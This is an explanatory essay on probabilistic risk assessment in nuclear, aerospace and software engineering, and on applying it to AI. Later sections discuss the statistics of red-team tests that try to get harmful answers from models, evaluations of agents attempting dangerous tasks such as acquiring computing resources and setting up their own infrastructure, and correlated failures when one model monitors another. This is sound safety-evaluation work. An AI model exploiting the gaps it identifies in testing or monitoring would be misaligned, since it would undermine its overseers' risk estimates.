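# Trusting simulated risk models of AI deployments before field data exists: lessons from nuclear and aerospace risk assessment

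## How a risk estimate is built before any accident has happened

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail badly. Analysts list the ways the system can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the probabilities. Engineers developed the method largely for nuclear reactors and for missiles and spacecraft, where nobody can wait for a long accident record before deciding whether a design is safe enough. AI developers and regulators now want similar estimates of how often a new model will misbehave once millions of people use it, and how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe.

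Such estimates are hard to validate, which means checking whether a model's outputs match the world closely enough for a stated use. The obvious way is to compare them with field data, the records of how a system behaved in real use. Severe accidents have left few such records, and engineers build risk models to keep these accidents rare. If a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) shows that a total power failure would probably damage a plant's reactor fuel, the owner can install another generator, and the accident that would have confirmed the analysis becomes less likely. Something similar happened in the United States in 1988, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, began to require that plants withstand a complete loss of alternating current for a set time. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*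 that PRA findings prompted the rule. They also acknowledge that PRA generally deals with accidents too rare for validation against accident statistics.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. It said that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The clean record was consistent with that estimate, but also with much higher risks. Even if the chance were ten times higher, at one in 2,000, there would be about a 90% chance of no melt in 200 reactor-years.

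### Initiating events, event trees and fault trees

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) sets out the ways a system can fail, how likely each is, and the harm that would follow. The analysis begins with an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident sequence, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram of what could follow. Each safeguard adds a fork, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each complete path through the tree is a possible sequence of events that ends either in an accident or safely.

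Analysts usually estimate the probabilities at the forks of an event tree with a fault tree. They start with an unwanted result, such as "the emergency pumps deliver no water", and work back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. If two things must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the analyst can approximate the combined probability by adding the two, as long as both are small. The smaller failures are ordinary events for which records exist. Rasmussen's team used data on pumps, pipes and valves, together with the likelihood of operator and maintenance errors, to estimate how often whole systems would fail. According to the study for the NRC, there were no data on total failure for some of these systems.

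The frequency of one accident sequence is then a product:

frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the first safeguard fails × probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed

Adding up all the sequences that damage a reactor's fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses outside power with a frequency of 0.05 a year. This means that the intervals between losses average 20 years, though individual intervals vary. For an event with a frequency of one in 10,000 years, the average interval is theoretical, since no plant will run that long. The frequency can still be used to calculate the chance of an accident over a plant's life or across a fleet. For example, a hundred reactors, each with that accident frequency, would together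 have about a one in a hundred chance of an accident each year.

### Two safeguards and one assumption

In a hypothetical plant, a disturbance happens once in ten years. Two safeguards can each prevent it from causing an accident, and each fails once in a hundred demands. The event tree has three paths.

| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No accident | 0.099 |
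| Fails | Works | No accident | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Accident | 0.00001 |

The bottom line is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one accident in 100,000 years.

The evidence for the three inputs is decent. Fifty plants of this kind would record about five disturbances a year, so the disturbance rate would soon be well known. Staff can test the safeguards regularly, and a thousand tests of either one would produce about ten failures. But testing one safeguard at a time doesn't show how often both fail together. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 assumes that a failure of the first safeguard doesn't change the reliability of the second. The result depends on this assumption, and none of the numbers in the table test it.

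Suppose both safeguards draw on one battery, and a dead battery accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures. Each still fails once in a hundred demands, so its test record looks the same. But both now fail together a little more than once in a thousand demands, and the expected interval between accidents falls from 100,000 years to about 9,000. If the analyst had instead underestimated one safeguard's failure rate by a factor of two, the interval would have fallen only to 50,000 years. Engineers call the failure of several supposedly independent safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

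In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), recounts a dispute from around 1970 over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when a routine disturbance called for it. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's advisory committee, estimated that shutdown failed about once in a thousand demands. His figure allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect like the one that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds of the whole accident at less than one in 400 trillion. A number that small is hard to reach without multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), called such figures "fake probabilities". The commission's staff settled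 on an informal target of one in ten million for any single accident scenario, which Wellock notes would take generations of operating experience to verify.

### Kinds of doubt

The battery and the factor of two are different kinds of error. Guidance the NRC issued in 2017 distinguishes between them and adds a third kind.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the analyst accepts. In the invented plant, the safeguards might fail once in 50 demands, or once in 200. Analysts replace each number with a range of values, weighted by plausibility, and carry the ranges through the calculation.

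Model-form uncertainty (which the NRC calls "model uncertainty") is doubt about whether a model's structure and assumptions represent the system correctly. Independence is one such assumption. Others are more physical, such as whether an emergency requires one working pump or two, or how the seals on a coolant pump behave once their own cooling stops. Analysts usually pick one approach, then check how much the result changes under a credible alternative.

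Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has left out ways to fail. Analysts can calculate a pessimistic upper limit on the risk from a deliberate omission, but not from one that nobody has noticed, so the NRC relies on safety margins for the latter. Early reactor PRAs, for example, concentrated on plants running at full power. Siu and colleagues report that a 1990 French study showed that the core damage frequency during shutdown and low-power operation could, under some conditions, be comparable to that at full power. Rasmussen's team had conceded that there was "no way of proving" that their list of accident sequences was complete, though they thought a systematic search made a serious omission unlikely.

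Only parameter uncertainty has a routine mathematical treatment, so the error band printed beside a risk estimate tends to cover little else. A narrow band is therefore not evidence that the model's structure is right or that its list of accident scenarios is complete.

Engineers also distinguish randomness (aleatory uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). The number of times a pump will fail in its next hundred starts is random, even to someone who knows its true failure rate. Uncertainty about the rate itself comes from ignorance, which more testing reduces. Where to draw the line is a modelling choice, but it matters for reading results, because the core damage frequency describes randomness and the spread around it describes ignorance. Siu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is 90 percent sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between one in a million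 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the analyst's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as PRA analysts commonly assume in such cases, the median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is higher, at 2.7 in 100,000, because it is raised by the small chance of a much higher frequency. Anyone who later compares the estimate with an accident record needs to know whether it is the median or the mean.

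### Correct code and a correct model

Validation is easily confused with verification, the usual engineering term for the more modest check that code runs correctly. For the invented plant, verification would mean confirming that the program contains the branches the analyst drew and calculates 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 as 1/100,000. The program could pass every such test even if the model left out the shared battery.

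Whether a model is valid also depends on what it is used for. A model might be good enough to show that a second generator would reduce risk more than a stronger pipe, but not good enough to support the claim that the plant will have one accident in 100,000 years. In place of an accident record, Siu and colleagues base the NRC's confidence in its models on the data used for individual parts, reviews of the models, and inspections and studies of operating experience that have exposed modelling errors. This evidence supports the estimates for parts such as pumps better than it supports the estimate of the plant's total risk.

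They also deny that PRAs make predictions at all. A model of two fair dice gives seven as the most likely sum, with a probability of one in six, and a single throw of twelve does not show that the model is wrong. But a long run of twelves would count against it. A PRA that assigns frequencies to accidents can be tested in the same way, although the data accumulate very slowly.

### Where the method came from

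Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. Nuclear officials badly needed a method like this. In 1957 they had polled experts and estimated the chance of a major accident at roughly one in a million per reactor-year. When they tried again in the mid-1960s, one contractor used scanty operating data and estimated one accident in 500 years of operation, while a second estimate ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 million billion years. Wellock reports that regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish them.

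The 1975 study introduced a method that combined event trees and fault trees. It took about 60 people three years. The study had a rough reception. Its estimate of one in 20,000 surprised even those who had commissioned it, because they had expected one in a million. Much of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the giant pipe break that plant designers had prepared for.

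NASA tried quantitative risk assessment early and then gave it up. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) puts the chance of success at "less than 5 percent" and reports that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". The agency turned to qualitative methods, such as listing how each part could fail and with what effect. It did not consider quantitative assessment again until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to a NASA overview by Boyer (2018).

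Apollo lost no crew in space. Jones thinks many at NASA took this as proof that the estimate was wrong, but he believes fear of the risk led to the careful design that brought the crews home. The flight record can't show which view is right, because nobody flew the same missions without the extra care.

### Three kinds of estimate for AI

PRA needs to be adapted for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption works for a plant with known components, but less well for a language model, which takes on open-ended tasks, reasons opaquely, and makes errors that can look like correct answers. For AI, completeness and model-form uncertainty are therefore likely to matter more than the precision of any input.

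How much this matters depends on what is being estimated. The most modest AI estimate is a forecast, based on simulated use, of how often a model will misbehave. In a deployment simulation, a developer replays past user conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often it does something wrong. Such misbehaviour may be common enough that the developer can check the forecast against records from real use soon after release.

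A scenario model is the kind that most closely resembles a reactor PRA. It is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or frequency for each step. For a certain kind of cyberattack, the model might estimate how many people attempt it, how often an attempt succeeds with the AI's help, and how much damage follows. Some modellers use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step can depend on what happened at other steps. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage over simpler models that treat the steps as independent, but they warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers for such a network from experts, meaning probabilities that match how often the events occur.

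Experts can also estimate the probability of the final outcome directly, without working through the chain of events. A specialist may well consider factors that a scenario model leaves out, such as defenders who react once attacks become costly. But a direct estimate has no separate steps to test. Unless the experts explain their reasoning, an outsider can judge the number only by how accurate the same people's probabilities have been on other questions.

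## What few failures can show, and how the parts are tested

A record without accidents still limits how high the accident rate can plausibly be. Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing at every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

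(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Before the 1975 study, reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a melt, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, or one melt in 67 reactor-years. The study's own estimate was 300 times lower, so nearly all of its support had to come from the model. A hundred identical reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without a melt to support a figure of one in a million per reactor-year from the operating record alone. A single melt in that time would leave the figure unsupported, because the upper limit over n reactor-years rises from 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

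*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of an AI model. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts meant to draw out such answers. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still, by the 95% limit, give harmful answers to nearly six in every thousand similar prompts.

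Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two harm rates, one of them half the other. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, all 520 prompts reduce those odds by less than a quarter. Once the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Using a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages, and for rare, catastrophic harms there are few dangerous models to measure them on.

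All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Five hundred rewordings of one request are not five hundred trials.

### One accident in 3,840 reactor-years

The rule of three ignores what people knew before the trials began. Bayesian methods start from that knowledge, and when there have been very few accidents, the starting estimate strongly affects the result. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years of American light-water reactor operation through 2013.

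Analysts commonly treat such accidents as a Poisson process, in which they happen independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of x accidents in T reactor-years is then

(λT)ˣ e^(−λT) / x!

The analyst expresses earlier knowledge of λ as a prior distribution. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Multiplying it by the Poisson formula gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + x and b + T. This posterior distribution describes belief about λ after the evidence, and its mean is (a + x)/(b + T). The prior works like an imaginary record of a accidents in b reactor-years, to which the analyst adds the real record.

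The table applies four priors to the same single accident.

| Prior | Posterior | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamma(0, 0) | gamma(1, 3840) | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Jeffreys: gamma(0.5, 0) | gamma(1.5, 3840) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 980 |
| Flat: gamma(1, 0) | gamma(2, 3840) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,920 | 1 in 810 |
| gamma(0.5, 10,000) | gamma(1.5, 13,840) | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 3,500 |

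The first three priors are all attempts to express ignorance. Siu and colleagues use the first for this calculation. The second, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an imaginary accident, which raises the mean by 50%. The flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand and doubles the mean. With a hundred real accidents, the extra half would have raised the mean by half a percent.

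The fourth prior has a mean of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, which was the 1975 study's estimate, and carries about as much weight as observing half an accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Including Three Mile Island roughly doubles that estimate. Two people who updated correctly on the same evidence, one from this prior and one from the flat prior, would reach estimates that differ by almost a factor of five.

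Siu and colleagues warn that priors meant to express ignorance suit cases with enough data to make the prior's exact shape unimportant, and that real decisions call for a prior based on what engineers know. That advice is sound, but much of what engineers know about reactors comes from PRAs. If the prior draws on a PRA, an accident rate estimated from that prior and the accident record isn't a fully independent check on the PRA.

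### Software that must almost never fail

Computer scientists reached the same limit by a different argument in 1993. Regulators wanted critical systems in airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with such a system would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

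Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing the requirement implies. If the allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the software's average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a decent estimate.

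Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms. If an observer starts with a flat prior and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will survive another 1,000. For the same test to give a 50% chance of surviving another million hours, the observer needs a much more favourable prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the observer must believe before any testing that the program has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the 1,000 hours of testing add four percentage points.

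Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose faults were removed as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it hadn't.

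Testing can establish very low failure rates for one kind of system, which rarely receives inputs in service but can be tested on them quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight-control software takes in ten or more inputs a second. But computers have become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, and that the main doubts are now whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Similarly, running a language model on ten million prompts can reveal quite rare misbehaviour, provided that the prompts resemble real use and the grader recognises the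 misbehaviour.

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidance barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developer said. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have a second, separate safeguard.

### Starting from the least favourable belief

If the conclusion depends so much on the prior, an assessor can at least use conservative Bayesian inference to keep unnoticed optimism out of the prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favorable to the claim under review.

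Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in a million demands, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The claim to be supported is that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in a million. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the system breaks the claim but is still fairly likely to pass its tests. After n clean tests, the engineer's confidence in the claim is

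0.9 × (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ]

After 30,000 clean tests this comes to 99.4%. It would be 95% if the engineer had been 50% sure at the start, and 68% if only 10% sure. The method still needs a prior belief, but it shows exactly which one the conclusion depends on, so a reviewer can ask what justifies the 90%.

Caution of this sort requires much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the number needed rises to 46,861. For some choices of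 ranges, after a single failure, no number of later successes can justify the claim.

Self-driving cars are an obvious candidate for the method. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finding that establishing very low accident rates through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), concludes that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims, and that the gains are largest when the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins.

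If tests are not assumed to be independent, a conservative assessor with weak prior evidence can even become less confident in the software as tests without failures accumulate, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A very long series of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that each test more or less repeats the one before, in which case later successes add almost no evidence to the first.

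### Measuring the parts and calculating the whole

Reactor engineers mostly avoid these problems by testing components and calculating the reliability of the whole system from the results.

Testing the safeguards separately takes far fewer tests than testing them together. In the invented plant of the previous section, a thousand tests of each safeguard would give its failure rate to within roughly a factor of two. The calculated chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and demonstrating that figure directly would take 30,000 joint tests without a joint failure. Demonstrating the plant's accident frequency of one in 100,000 years would take 300,000 years of accident-free operation.

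The NRC has been able to check the calculations for whole safety systems against operating data. In the 1990s it sponsored a series of studies of how often such systems had worked in operation. One covered the backup pumps that supply water to a plant's steam generators, using data from 1987 to 1995. Siu and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison by Rasmuson and others (not the Rasmussen of the 1975 study) between these statistics and the reliability figures that PRAs had calculated. The two were reasonably consistent for four of the five types of system, and there was too little operating data to judge the fifth.

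This is some of the best direct evidence for reactor PRA, because it tests a calculated result and not just an input. NRC studies of individual components also found general agreement with the failure rates used in PRAs, but that is less impressive because those rates come from operating experience in the first place. Siu and colleagues say the agreement is no surprise. The system comparison also tests the fault trees, but it covers only systems that are used often enough for their failures to be counted. A core damage sequence requires several such systems to fail during the same emergency, and we can learn little about how often that happens from four agreements out of five.

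Some evaluations of AI agents follow a similar plan. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps, such as acquiring computing resources and setting up its own infrastructure, evaluators split the task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared position at each milestone and record whether it reaches the next. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse what it means if the agent fails every time.

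The example has four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case compatible with this record is a success rate of about 9% at every milestone, which gives the agent a 1-in-17,000 chance of passing all four in an uninterrupted run. The evaluators want to know how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task exceeds 1%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts (185 with a more exact computer-assisted bound). If it keeps its progress after a failure, the answer is 10. The test record is the same in both cases, because testing the milestones one at a time does not reveal whether the agent will keep its progress in deployment.

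Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that, whatever happened earlier in the attempt, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared position. They state that the evaluation doesn't test this. Reactor analysts make a similar assumption when they apply a pump's failure rate from monthly tests to a pump that must start during a fire.

Littlewood and Strigini add that analysts often derive the structure of the calculation from the design. If the designer overlooked a way the system could fail, the fault tree is likely to omit it too, and better component data will not correct the omission.

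### Common-cause failure

The simplest way to allow for common-cause failure is a beta factor, written β, which is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components at once. If each of two safeguards fails with probability Q, then

probability that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. In the invented plant, Q is 1/100 and a disturbance occurs once in ten years.

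| β | Both safeguards fail | Average interval between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 100,000 years |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 50,000 years |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,700 | 17,000 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 9,250 years |
| 0.2 | 1 in 480 | 4,800 years |

The shared battery of the previous section corresponds to a β of 0.1. Even a β of 0.01, where one failure in a hundred is shared, halves the interval. Once β reaches a few percent, the first term dominates and the accident frequency is nearly proportional to β, so a factor-of-three uncertainty in β creates almost as much uncertainty in the accident frequency.

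A common cause also limits how much further safeguards can help. If failures were independent, a third identical safeguard would lengthen the interval from 100,000 years to 10 million. With a β of 0.1 and a shared cause that disables all three, it would lengthen the interval only from 9,250 years to just under 10,000.

Measuring β is much harder than measuring Q. If β is 0.1, a thousand tests of both safeguards together produce about one joint failure, and there is a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants, assuming the plants share the same weaknesses.

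In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives each generator an illustrative one-in-ten chance of failing in a year and assumes they fail independently. The chance of losing exactly 12 in one year is then about one in 100 billion. In the beta-factor formula, a β of just 0.01 would have put the chance of losing all 13 at about one in 1,000 a year. That is not a good estimate either, because an analyst would take β from records of failures such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error, and those records contain no tsunamis. Floods need to be modeled separately, as initiating events with their own frequencies.

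Software designers hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli show why this independence is hard to test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was. The joint failure rate enters the calculation directly, not as a product of the versions' higher individual rates, so measuring it requires testing on the scale needed to verify the whole system's required reliability.

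Experiments were possible only on much less reliable programs, and they gave evidence against the assumption that versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

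Versions of a program written by separate teams can fail together because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 100 overall, but both fail together on one in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were unrelated. Something similar is likely when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another, since a request that causes one model to fail may well cause the other to fail too.

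Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an AI version of the shared battery. In their example, an agent's success at a task depends on one hidden factor, which is present in a small fraction of attempts and makes every step succeed. Testing each milestone separately, with a fresh start, shows only that small success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones greatly understates the chance of passing both in the same attempt, which is the same as the chance of passing one.

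### Human action

Operators start pumps, close valves and decide which emergency procedure applies, so a PRA also needs the probability that a crew will fail to do these things in time. The methods for estimating it are called human reliability analysis (HRA). The analyst typically takes a basic error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, training and the clarity of the instruments. Crews seldom face real emergencies, so analysts have much less failure data for crews than for pumps.

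The closest thing to a component test is a control-room simulator. The International HRA Empirical Study used the one at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with a ruptured steam-generator tube, first in a straightforward scenario and then in one where the rupture was harder to recognise. Later runs simulated a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Without seeing how the crews had performed, teams of analysts using a range of HRA methods estimated how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions and described what would make those actions difficult.

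The teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Teams that used the same method also disagreed, which suggests that the estimates depended a good deal on the analyst's understanding of what the crew would face, not only on the method's formulas. No method was clearly the best.

The simulator could show which actions were hard, because several crews failed at them, but it gave much less information about the easy ones. If all fourteen crews succeed at an action, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is still 19%. Analysts doing a PRA may need to know whether crews fail at it once in 100 attempts or once in 1,000, and fourteen successes are nearly as likely at the higher rate as at the lower.

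One crew's errors are also not independent of each other. A crew that mistakes a tube rupture for some other leak will follow the wrong procedure, and may miss every later step that depends on the diagnosis. An analyst who multiplies a one-in-100 chance of missing the first step by a one-in-100 chance of missing the second assumes that missing the first doesn't make missing the second more likely.

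## Errors in the structure of the model

An analyst who treats two errors by the same crew as independent and multiplies their probabilities has made a mistake in the structure of the model. Better data on either error won't correct it. In the hypothetical plant from the first section, a disturbance happens once in ten years and each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred demands. These numbers give very different results depending on how the model is structured.

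| Structure | Average interval between accidents |
|---|---|
| One working safeguard is enough, and the two fail independently | 100,000 years |
| One is enough, but a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared battery | 9,250 years |
| Both safeguards must work | 500 years |

A thousand tests of each safeguard fit all three rows equally well. More tests would narrow the uncertainty around each result, but they can't show which row describes the plant. Staff would have to test the safeguards together to tell the first two rows apart. The third row depends on how much cooling an emergency requires, which staff can't learn by counting pump failures.

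Even the routine treatment of parameter uncertainty involves a choice about the model's structure. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) warn in the NRC guidance mentioned earlier, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, that if an analyst takes two failure rates from the same data, an error in one is also an error in the other. Suppose both safeguards have the same unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be one in 50 or one in 200. The mean is one in 80, and squaring it gives one joint failure in 6,400 demands. But if the rate is high for one safeguard, it is high for the other too, so the right calculation is to square each possible rate and then average the squares, which gives one in 4,700.

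### A good fit to the wrong curve

Fitting a model to field data can hide a structural error. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) uses an example by the statisticians Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, in which a machine's output depends on the effort x that someone puts in. The true output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), where 0.65 is the machine's basic efficiency and the denominator stands for losses that grow with effort. The model omits these losses and gives the output as θx, where θ is fitted to the data.

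If the analyst has precise measurements spread evenly over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the best-fitting θ is about 0.57.

| Effort | True output | Fitted model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.66 | +31% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.32 | +74% |

The model fits the available measurements reasonably well. More measurements in the same range would make the analyst more confident that θ is 0.57, but that value is not the machine's efficiency and gives bad predictions at high effort.

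### Weighting alternative models

Analysts who can't tell which structure is right can run several models and average the results:

risk = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each R is one model's estimate, and each w is the probability that the model is correct. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that the invented plant's safeguards share a battery, the average is 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/9,250, or about one accident in 50,000 years, which is twice the risk estimated without a shared battery.

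New evidence changes the models' weights by Bayes' rule if the models give that evidence different probabilities. The chance of a thousand joint tests without a joint failure is 90% if the safeguards are independent and 34% if they share the battery. A clean result would therefore cut the weight on the shared-battery model from 10% to 4%, while one joint failure in the thousand tests would raise it to 31%. Testing each safeguard alone a thousand times would leave the weight at 10%, because both models predict the same results for separate tests.

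The formula assumes that one of the listed models is right. If the real danger is a flood in the basement where both safeguards' cables run, and no model includes that basement, the weights still add up to one but the average leaves out the flood. An average over rival models of AI risk would likewise leave out any danger that none of them includes. An average can also hide a disagreement that a decision-maker ought to see. The average for the plant is one in 50,000, but neither model gives that figure.

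Drouin and colleagues say this approach is not typical in reactor PRA. The exceptions they name are a large 1990 NRC study and a procedure for estimating earthquake hazards, where specialists have long held competing models.

### An adjustment factor on the result

A cheaper method keeps one model and corrects its output:

true value = E × model's result

E is an uncertain factor that analysts estimate from the model's past errors or from judgement. Suppose the model gives one accident in 100,000 years, and an analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is within a factor of ten of this. The spread is the same as in the first section's core damage example, so the mean is again 2.7 in 100,000, even though the analyst thinks the model is as likely to be too high as too low. The factor of 2.7 is e^(1.4²/2), where 1.4 (ln 10 ÷ 1.645) is the standard deviation of ln E. NASA uses a similar method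 when it sets margins for risks missing from its models.

A correction factor based on past errors is only useful if the next error resembles them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Multiplying later estimates by two or three might have worked for another bomb with the same fuel, but it would have made a good estimate for a bomb without lithium-7 too high.

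A single factor is also little help in choosing between designs, because it raises the estimates for a plant with one battery and a plant with two by the same proportion, even though the suspected error affects only the plant with one.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term

A model's error usually varies with the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, replaced the single factor with a correction that varies too, and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation of Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, the formula is

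y(x) = η × s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is a field measurement under conditions x, such as distance from the release. The simulator's output is s, and θ stands for inputs nobody can measure directly. The scaling constant η is often set to one, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ is the part of reality that the simulator misses even with the best values of θ.

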